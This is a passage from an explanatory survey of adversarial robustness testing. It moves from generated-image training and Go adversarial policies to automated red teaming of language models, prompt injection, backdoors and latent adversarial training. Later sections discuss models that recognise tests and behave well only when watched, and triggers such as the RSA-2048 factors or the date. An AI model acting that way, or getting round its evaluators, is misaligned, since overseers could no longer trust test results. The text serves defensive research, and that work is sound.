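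### The plateau near 90%

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the method with a newer diffusion model and got better results from half as many images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then measured how much more the method could improve robustness.

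| Work | Generated images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record without extra data | none | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.71% |

Bartoldson's team trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combines errors on ordinary and perturbed images:

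$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generator. In one version of the fit, $E$ was 0.56 for one of the best available generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one, so a better generator would reduce $E$ but not to zero.

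The formula also suggested that the earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Another network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, though the generator itself had been trained on real photographs.

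Under the fitted law, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with a perfect generator. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024. The record model used a little over $10^{21}$, so this estimate extrapolates by about nine orders of magnitude and the exact figure is unreliable. But further gains clearly require more and more compute. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review by Brau, Piras and colleagues, still gives Bartoldson's 74% as the best result on this test.

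Part of the plateau comes from the test itself. Bartoldson's team took the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best model and showed them to three team members and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the perturbation had made a horse, for example, look like another animal.

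On this evidence, the assumption that no permitted change alters the true answer failed for about 7% of the 10,000 test images. That share may differ with other judges or datasets, since there were only three judges, all from the same team, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%.

Brau and colleagues mainly cover networks that come with a mathematical guarantee. For each input, such a network can calculate a distance within which no change to the pixels will alter its answer. Training on generated images helps here too, raising the share of test images that are both classified correctly and guaranteed by up to 8%. They cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. They also note that the guarantee covers stability rather than correctness, so if a network misreads a snowy stop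 sign as a speed limit, the guarantee may apply to that same wrong answer for every similar image.

### Why robust accuracy doesn't measure the fringe

The images this method adds come mostly from the common parts of the data. If a generator reproduced the sign reader's data faithfully, 300 million images would include about 6,000 snowy stop signs, up from the original 20. But the other signs would multiply at the same rate, so snowy ones would still make up one image in 50,000 and have the same small influence on training. All 6,000 would also derive from the same 20 photographs and whatever else the generator had learned about snow. The stop sign lying upside down on a lorry would appear in only about six images, even if the generator combined the parts of that scene perfectly.

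Rob-GAN attributes its gains to the generator filling in images between known ones, and the larger experiments are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues provide some further evidence. They counted how many independent directions in its internal representation a classifier needs to keep 99% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and found that adding generated images reduced this from 14 to 11. They suggest this may be because images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real photographs, as earlier work had found. A simpler representation can make a model more reliable on typical images, but it could also discard details that matter only for unusual ones.

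The test has the same bias towards common images. CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, and the test attack makes the same small pixel changes as the training attack. If the company tested its sign reader this way, 10,000 images would probably include no snowy stop sign. The score could rise from 57% to 74% even if the model got no better at reading snowy signs, or got worse.

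### When the attack changes

A classifier faces a harder test when the attack differs from the one it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers only on the usual kind of attack, which limits how much any one pixel can change, then tested the classifiers on both that kind and attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others barely change.

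The results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 20 million generated images scored 67.31% on the attack it had trained for and 70.25% on an unfamiliar one. Wang's record network, which was much larger and trained on 50 million, scored 70.69% on the familiar attack but only 69.78% on the unfamiliar one. On ImageNet, adding 4 million generated images raised one type of network's accuracy on both attacks. For another type, it raised accuracy on the familiar attack from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered it on the unfamiliar one from 53.26% to 50.75%.

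Huang's team got more consistent gains by using a diffusion model's internal activations as well as its images. During training, they add a little noise to an image $x$, run it through the diffusion model, and record the activations $d(x)$. The classifier is then rewarded for representing the perturbed image in a similar way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda \cos\big(p(r(x+\delta)),\, d(x)\big)$$

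Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $r$ is the classifier's internal representation, $p$ is a small network that converts $r$ into the same form as $d(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. With 20 million generated images on CIFAR-10, adding this term raised accuracy by 0.55 points on the familiar attack and 1.52 on the unfamiliar one. For the ImageNet network that had lost accuracy on the unfamiliar attack, the gains were 0.65 and 5.06 points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the same diffusion model produced both the images and the activations, so the model had learned something useful that the classifier did not pick up from the images alone.

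In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that models trained on several attacks at once were less robust to each attack than models trained on that attack alone. They also analysed a simple case in which one strong feature and many weak ones indicate the right answer. An attack that makes a large change to one feature can reverse the strong one, and an attack that makes small changes to every feature can reverse all the weak ones, so a classifier that relies on either kind of feature fails against one of the attacks.

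Both of these studies still used mostly small or simple changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later revised), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a test from 18 new attacks that don't fit the usual limits on pixel changes, including one that adjusts simulated snowfall to cause errors. They found that the usual measures of robustness did not capture how well a model would withstand attacks it had not trained on.

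In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked whether large amounts of real data would help instead. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against changes such as shifted colours, patterned overlays, image corruptions and artistic renderings. On average, each tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points, but the models trained on more data were usually also larger. When the team separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only about 0.5. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower it by about 2 points. The most robust model had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, less than a hundredth of the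 largest collection.

Zimmerli's team also trained three classifiers on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The classifiers learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Similarly, the sign reader might learn from images of mud-splashed signs to handle patches of any shape, but still fail on snow because the patches are white instead of brown.

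### Whether unrealistic failures protect against realistic ones

Small pixel changes take little computation, but in many fields they produce inputs that could never occur. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on such inputs protects a model against realistic attacks. It compared three tasks: classifying text, detecting network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and detecting malicious Windows programs.

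For text, the unrealistic attack swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful character swaps but only 7.3% of the successful synonym swaps. The researchers trained classifiers on examples from each attack and measured their accuracy under TextFooler.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on character swaps | Trained on synonym swaps |
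|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on character swaps helped a little, and using four times as many brought no further improvement. But training on TextFooler's synonym swaps also protected the classifiers well against a second synonym attack that they had not trained on. Dyrmishi and colleagues mapped the classifier's representations of the examples and found that the character swaps clustered in a few places, while the synonym swaps were spread widely along the boundary between the classes. Adding more character swaps in the same few places left the rest of the boundary uncovered.

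Botnet detection gave the opposite result. Its inputs are numbers that must be consistent with each other, since total bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack ignored such rules, and none of its examples could have come from real traffic. Yet training on them raised accuracy under the realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% to 100% on all three datasets. The two attacks had moved the inputs in nearly the same direction and changed the same feature most.

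In the malware task, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection. These examples moved the inputs in different directions from the realistic attack, and much less far. Realistic examples also took longest to generate in this task, at about 45 seconds each compared with 0.002 seconds for unrealistic ones, because the attack has to alter a working program without breaking it.

An implausible generated image may therefore still be useful for training if it exposes the same weakness as a real fringe input. But Dyrmishi's team could identify the unrealistic examples that did this only because they had realistic ones for comparison. Developers have no realistic examples of a kind of fringe input that nobody has seen.

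It can also be hard to say what counts as realistic. Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), describes a survey of 378 people about text altered by leading attack methods. It concluded that existing attacks are impractical where people read the text. For tables of numbers, Dyrmishi adds a layer to the generator that corrects any output that breaks a known rule. This made the generated attacks more successful without slowing the generator down. Someone who knows the field has to supply the rules, so this method also relies on outside information.

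### Go programs and opponents that keep learning

Most of these tests keep the same attacks after the model has trained against them. In the board game Go, researchers have instead trained new opponents against each improved program. Go also avoids two of the problems with generated images. Any position reached by legal moves is a valid input, and the rules determine who has won, so no one has to judge realism or supply labels.

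KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could learn the trick and use it unaided. Self-play had evidently not taught KataGo to handle these positions, despite the enormous number of games it had played.

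*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions that showed the trick. The second repeatedly trained a new opponent and then trained the program to beat it. The third replaced the program's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program.

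Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring trick. Repeated training had taught the programs to recognize particular versions of it, but not to judge whether a ring of stones is safe. The sign reader could likewise learn to read one generator's snowy signs and still fail when real snow covers a different part of the sign.

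## Generated test prompts for language models

Developers test language models much as researchers tested KataGo, by having one program try to make another fail. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores how harmful each answer is. Developers can then use those scores to train the attacker to write more prompts like the ones that drew harmful answers. They can also train the target to give better answers to those prompts.

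A language model that generates test prompts has usually been trained on a huge collection of text, so it rarely lacks material. But once training rewards it for successful attacks, it tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them.

Suppose the traffic-sign company adds a chat assistant to its cars. A fringe input might be a worried parent's question about a child's medicine, asked half in English and half in Polish. The attacker may be able to write that question and still never do so.

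### Training an attacker on a score

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacker used the same underlying language model, and the team trained a smaller model to detect offensive replies. They first gave the attacker little more than the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and collected half a million questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, producing 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test.

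They then used these results to look for more questions that would draw offensive replies. One method put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's instructions as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with $r$ near 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with $r$ near 0. Another method trained the attacker to imitate the earlier questions that had drawn offensive replies.

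Reinforcement learning was the most effective method. The attacker writes a question, receives a reward that rises with the classifier's score, and adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded questions more likely. These questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

The training objective helps to explain this. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the probability before training, and $R(x)$ the expected reward. To keep the prompts readable, developers usually penalize the attacker for moving too far from its starting point, and it maximizes

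$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the earlier solution for an image generator that balances realism against error, so equally successful prompts keep their original relative frequencies. Suppose 3.7% of the original prompts earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After ideal training, nearly every prompt succeeds, but each successful prompt is only about 27 times as common as before. If the attacker originally wrote the parent's question once in a billion attempts, it would now write it about 27 times in a billion.

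Actual training does worse than this, because the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that once the attacker has found a few effective prompts, training reinforces those, and the reward doesn't encourage it to look for others. A larger penalty makes the prompts more varied but less often successful. With the largest of the three penalties Perez's team tried, the questions were about as varied and difficult as ones that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

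Attackers may also drift towards easy subjects. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* reports that attackers in its 2023 experiments tended to switch away from topics where their attacks seldom succeeded. This is efficient for collecting failures, but it moves the search away from topics where failures are rare and ordinary testing is likely to miss them.

### Rewarding new prompts

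Hong's team added terms to the objective that pay the attacker for variety:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ rewards randomness. The novelty rewards $B_i$ compare a prompt with every earlier one and fall as the similarity increases, so they shrink each time the attacker repeats a prompt. One novelty reward measures overlapping strings of words, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.

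Against a small model that continued film reviews, this produced much more varied prompts with about the same success rate. Against two instruction-following models, it also raised the success rate, probably because the attacker had to explore to find any prompts that worked against them. Sampling more randomly or raising $\beta$ did not give the same combination of variety and success.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic from a version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. But the examples that Hong and colleagues printed look like mistakes by the classifier. In one, the attacker asked what a child can do for a parent, and the target replied that children cannot support their parents at all. The classifier gave this poor but hardly toxic answer an 85% probability of being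 toxic. An attacker rewarded by a classifier can succeed by finding the classifier's errors instead of the target's, just as some of the "failures" in the image searches were images the GAN had drawn incorrectly.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on earlier prompts can encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to get varied attacks by varying the attacker's instructions. Their system, developed at OpenAI, first collects many different goals, each with its own test of success. It then trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given. The goals don't need to come with working attacks, so a language model can write them, or developers can extract them from records of earlier red teaming.

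Different goals did not stop the attacker from using the same style of prompt for all of them. The team therefore had it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for making each attempt unlike the previous ones. For attempt $p_T$, this reward is

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi(p_t),\, \phi(p_T)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding and sim measures similarity. In one version, the team first removed the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so that only differences in style counted. The system multiplies this reward by the reward for success, so a successful prompt that closely copies an earlier one earns almost nothing.

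Beutel and colleagues compared how several attackers performed against GPT-4 Turbo. They gave an attacker's prompts a higher diversity score when the prompts' embeddings were further apart.

| What the attacker's reward included | Diversity | Broke the general safety policy | Achieved the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only, as in Perez's method | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Success and novelty, as in Hong's method | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
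| Success at a specific goal | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| The same, with several differing attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |

An attacker with no such training scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded only 1% of the time. The new methods clearly improve the trade-off between diversity and success, although results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the novelty method.

The last column is less encouraging. Half of the reward for success came from a general classifier of harmful text and half from the test for the specific goal, and the attacker mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. If the car company gave such an attacker 5,000 goals, it might get thousands of successful prompts that test few of those goals.

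The attackers did better in a second task, prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text, such as a web page, interfere with what the target is doing for its user. Here, attackers earned the reward for success only if they achieved the specific goal they were assigned. An untrained attacker did so 2% of the time, and one trained to make several different attempts did so 42% of the time.

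All these diversity scores measure how much the prompts differ from one another, not coverage. Hong's team point out that a handful of very different prompts can score well and still leave out most of the prompts that would cause a failure. The scores can also overstate how varied the prompts are. When Beutel's team read the prompts from the novelty method, they found them fairly uniform despite their apparently high diversity.

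### Filling a grid of categories

Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of variety matter. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

The search picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and the search keeps the prompt that led to the more harmful answer. The search aims more often at cells where the current prompts work badly, which counteracts the drift towards easy topics. It can also use a successful prompt from one category as the starting point for another.

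After 2,000 rounds against two of Meta's Llama models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded. Nearly the same prompt can fit several cells, so the team kept the prompts varied by discarding any rewritten prompt that was too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate was 99%, but a measure of repeated wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues then filled 15 grids with prompts for a small Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those three grids' 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. General ability barely changed, with accuracy on school mathematics problems going from 22.4% to 21.9%. A different attack method, whose prompts the team had not used in training, fell from a 14% success rate to 0% on a separate set of harmful requests.

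But when the team reran the whole search on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The held-out prompts resembled the training prompts because they had come from searches against the old model, while the new search could target whatever weaknesses remained. The drop from 92% to 39% is much smaller than the first test suggested, but it is still substantial, and the team expect further rounds to help.

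### Categories that nobody named

In their experiments with quiz questions, Samvelyan's team define "coverage" as the share of grid cells that contain a prompt, and their method filled 97% of them. This figure measures how thoroughly the method searched the chosen categories, but not what share of people's actual questions those categories include, or whether one prompt is enough to represent everything in a cell.

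The parent's question might belong in a cell for medical advice, but a grid of risks and attack styles has no axis for mixed languages. The search could fill that cell with a question written only in English, and nothing in the grid would direct it to try a mixed-language one. It will explore mixed languages deliberately only if someone thinks to add an axis for them.

Adding an axis for every possible difference soon becomes impractical. With ten values on each axis, two axes give 100 cells, three give 1,000 and six give a million. The 2,000 rounds above amount to 20 per cell, so six axes would take 20 million rounds at the same rate.

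Developers can ask a language model to suggest the axes or goals, as Beutel's team did for prompt injection. This takes little effort and may well produce ideas the developers would have missed. However, the suggesting model has probably learned from much the same text as the attacker and target models, so its suggestions may have the same gaps. Records of what people have tried are a more independent source. Beutel's team extracted the goals for its tests of harmful answers from attacks written by human red teamers.

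The wording of red-teaming instructions affects what an attacker finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail. One attacker model followed all 45 versions against five targets, making 22,500 attacks in total.

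Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These two comparisons are less reliable than they look, because examples and definitions came with particular sets of original instructions, which also differed in other ways. The team did control which harm the instructions named, and changing it typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

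More detailed instructions sometimes made failures harder to find. Against the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they named a narrower kind. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the narrower requests triggered refusals. They call coverage "a design decision, not a discovery", and argue that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned.

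### People and programs as attackers

Human red teams came before automated ones and are still the main source of attack ideas that programs don't already include. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* released 38,961 attacks written by people. It found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while size made little difference for the other types it tested.

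Perez's team found that 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker model and at most 19% of those from the trained ones. The human testers more often provoked the chatbot, while the attacker model more often found innocent questions that drew offensive replies. A company that tested only with provocative questions could miss failures that affect ordinary customers.

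*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and human attacks on a shared set of challenges. Automated attacks had a higher success rate on most challenges, particularly those that required systematic exploration. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed creative reasoning or a new approach. If this pattern holds more widely, programs search a known category more thoroughly than people do but are less likely to notice that a category is missing.

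The success rates don't settle whether people or programs are better overall. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many inexperienced people, whose attempts lower the human average, and that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person. The comparison could change depending on whether successes are counted per attempt, per hour or per distinct failure. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgment instead of replacing it.

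Human judgment still matters for checking the scores. When Samvelyan's team applied their method to cybersecurity, an automatic judge counted every prompt as a success against all four target models. Human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

### Training a filter for very high reliability

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial training could almost eliminate one kind of failure. Their organization, Redwood Research, built a system to continue short stories without introducing any new injury to a character. One language model writes the next sentence, and a classifier rejects it if it might describe an injury. A failure occurs when the classifier accepts a sentence that introduces a new injury.

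The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. A language model then paraphrased these to make 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the examples. After each round, the team trained a new classifier, replacing some of the ordinary examples with an equal number of new ones.

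Contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes for the original. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The researchers judged that the remaining failures also tended to be less blatant.

Training did not measurably improve the classifier on ordinary text. In a test of 100,033 excerpts, people found 2,447 that described injuries. The original classifier missed two of them, and the later versions missed three, two and two. These counts are too small to rule out a modest gain. If training had halved the expected number of misses from two to one, the classifier would still have missed two or more in about a quarter of tests this size.

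Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, so it also rejected around a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could write another sentence. A driver asking the car's assistant for directions in an emergency might be less willing to wait for another answer when the filter rejects a good one.

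Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to replace the human attackers, but failed. In later checks at an ordinary threshold of 50%, the hardened classifier accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples set aside for validation, although most of them described injuries. At the stricter threshold, a researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write a description of a graphic injury that the classifier accepted.

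The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of their attacks. If so, it would be more likely to flag text that resembled an attack, but no better at detecting injuries in other text.

### Tests that the target can recognize

If a target model can distinguish generated tests from real use, it can behave well on the tests and badly afterwards, even without any intention to deceive. Generated prompts might be unusually long, follow a familiar template or ask for something harmful more directly than real users do, and training on them teaches the target to respond to those features.

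Suppose the car's assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of some type of real question, but never to a prompt that it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 90% of the generated prompts, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, one tenth of the true rate. The developers then train it on the failures. If it learns only to recognize 99% of the prompts, the measured rate falls to 0.01%, but drivers still get harmful answers to 1% of those questions.

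*Rainbow Teaming* doesn't show whether something like this happened. Learning either the style of the first 12 grids or how to handle those particular kinds of request would explain why the retrained model resisted prompts from the other three grids so much better than prompts from a new search. To tell these explanations apart, developers would need real requests of the same kinds that don't share the generated style. A large language model may be able to recognize tests more directly than Ziegler's classifier could, because its training text can include published test sets and descriptions of how developers use them.

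The attackers described above include some measures to keep their prompts realistic. Perez's team started from a model that writes fluent text and penalized it for moving away from that starting point. Beutel's team penalized long prompts, partly because real people are more likely to come up with short ones. For prompt injection, they inserted the generated instructions into existing examples of web pages and tool outputs, so only part of each test was artificial. The car company could similarly make small changes to recorded conversations, though this would keep the tests close to questions drivers had already asked.

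Developers can check realism by training a separate classifier to distinguish generated prompts from real ones, as a GAN's discriminator does with images. If the best possible classifier is right with probability $a$ on an equal mix of the two, then the target's failure rates on them satisfy

$$|f_{\text{generated}} - f_{\text{real}}| \le 2a - 1$$

If the best possible classifier were only 50.5% accurate, barely better than guessing, the two rates would differ by at most one percentage point. An actual classifier may be less accurate and could miss a difference that the target responds to. Even with the best possible classifier, the one-point margin is 10,000 times larger than a failure rate of one in a million.

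## Searching a model's internal states instead of its inputs

The attackers described so far have to produce the prompt, image or Go position that makes the target model fail. But a model can also fail on an input that nobody can produce yet, and red teaming cannot find that failure by trying inputs.

### Inputs that a model can recognize but nobody can write

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses an extreme example from Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the company RSA Security made by multiplying two secret primes. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check a pair of numbers with one multiplication, but an attacker trying to expose the fault would have to find the primes first. About $10^{305}$ primes are the right size, so guessing is hopeless. According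 to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the largest RSA number factored so far has 260 digits, and factoring a 250-digit one reportedly took tens of thousands of computers several months. If someone ever factors RSA-2048, the primes will appear on web pages, and the model will misbehave when it reads one of those pages.

With the temporary road sign, the obstacle was missing information. A generator that has the number RSA-2048 has all the information it needs, because the number determines its factors, but finding them would take far too much computation.

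Testers are unlikely to expect a car's chat assistant to react to prime numbers. Hubinger notes that a model could also use a simpler signal, such as the date, to detect whether its training is over. A red-teaming program can put a false date in a test input, but it can't accurately reproduce other evidence of the date, such as next year's news. Someone might plant such a condition on purpose, but Hubinger is more concerned that a model could develop one itself if it had learned to behave well only during training.

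### Describing an input instead of writing it

To address this, Christiano proposes relaxed adversarial training. The adversary, the program that looks for failures, only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates whether the target model would behave unacceptably on an input of that class, and training penalizes the model if it would.

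Christiano set two requirements for these descriptions. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model has a fault, it must be easy for the adversary to find a description that exposes it. The first requirement rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

Hubinger's version allows any description but takes into account how likely it is to come true. If $x$ is an input from actual use and $\alpha$ is a description, the chance of unacceptable behaviour is approximately

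$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(x \text{ fits } \alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha)$$

Suppose the factors turn up in one conversation in a billion and always cause harm, while questions about children's medicine in mixed English and Polish turn up in one in 100,000 and cause harm 1% of the time. The factors then cause harm in one conversation in a billion and the medicine questions in 100 in a billion, so the adversary would do better to report the medicine questions.

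Each product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. It can't exceed the overall failure rate, but it can be much lower. If a model has 1,000 unrelated faults that each cause one failure per billion conversations, the overall failure rate is one in a million, and a description of any single fault leaves out 99.9% of the failures.

The overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist yet, so it has to use the model's internals to predict what the model would do. For this to succeed, Hubinger argues, the overseer's probability estimates must be accurate, and every unsafe model must have a fault that the adversary can describe and the overseer will find plausible. Training must also be able to reach a safe model that the overseer can confirm is safe. This last condition may be the hardest, because the overseer should distrust any part of a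 model it doesn't understand. In the simplest form of the scheme, the overseer is a person who consults the model being examined, so an unsafe model's answers might mislead that person. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working unless the overseer has tools for examining how the model works internally.

### Changing the activations directly

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In latent adversarial training, the adversary leaves the input alone and changes the activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the target model into a first part $f$, which turns an input into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. The objective is

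$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is Mądry's formula with the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, added to the activations instead of the image. "Latent" here refers to the target model's activations, not to a GAN's latent space, whose vectors the generator turns into images.

If a model responds badly to the factors of RSA-2048, some of its activations must change when the factors appear. The adversary might be able to make the same change without knowing the factors, and training could then remove the bad response. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the usual reason for working in the middle of the network. The layers there represent abstract features, and changing those features may cause failures that the training data has no examples of.

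Casper and colleagues tested this by planting eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes the model give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Four triggers were patches pasted onto the image, and the other four were features some images already contained. The team then trained the classifier further on clean images, perturbing either the pixels or the activations, and tested it on the triggers and on 18 of the unusual attacks from Kaufmann's collection.

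Since increasing robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy, the team measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between the two. Perturbing activations improved that area by 68% more than perturbing pixels did, both for the new attacks and for the patch triggers. Most of the classifiers trained on pixel perturbations became less robust to the new attacks. For the natural triggers, the advantage of perturbing activations was only 1.5%. This result is more relevant to fringe inputs, which are more likely to contain an unusual real object than a pasted patch.

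The advantage was also small, about 1%, for classifiers trained on Ziegler's data about injuries and tested on adversarial examples that people had written. The team planted the same backdoors in a chat model, then trained it on each of two datasets. Perturbing activations removed the backdoors better than the competing method with one dataset and worse with the other. In these text experiments, the competing method perturbed the numbers that represent each word, so the results don't show whether latent training does better than training on written prompts.

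### Searching for a particular harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific aim. For each harmful request $x$, they prepared a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

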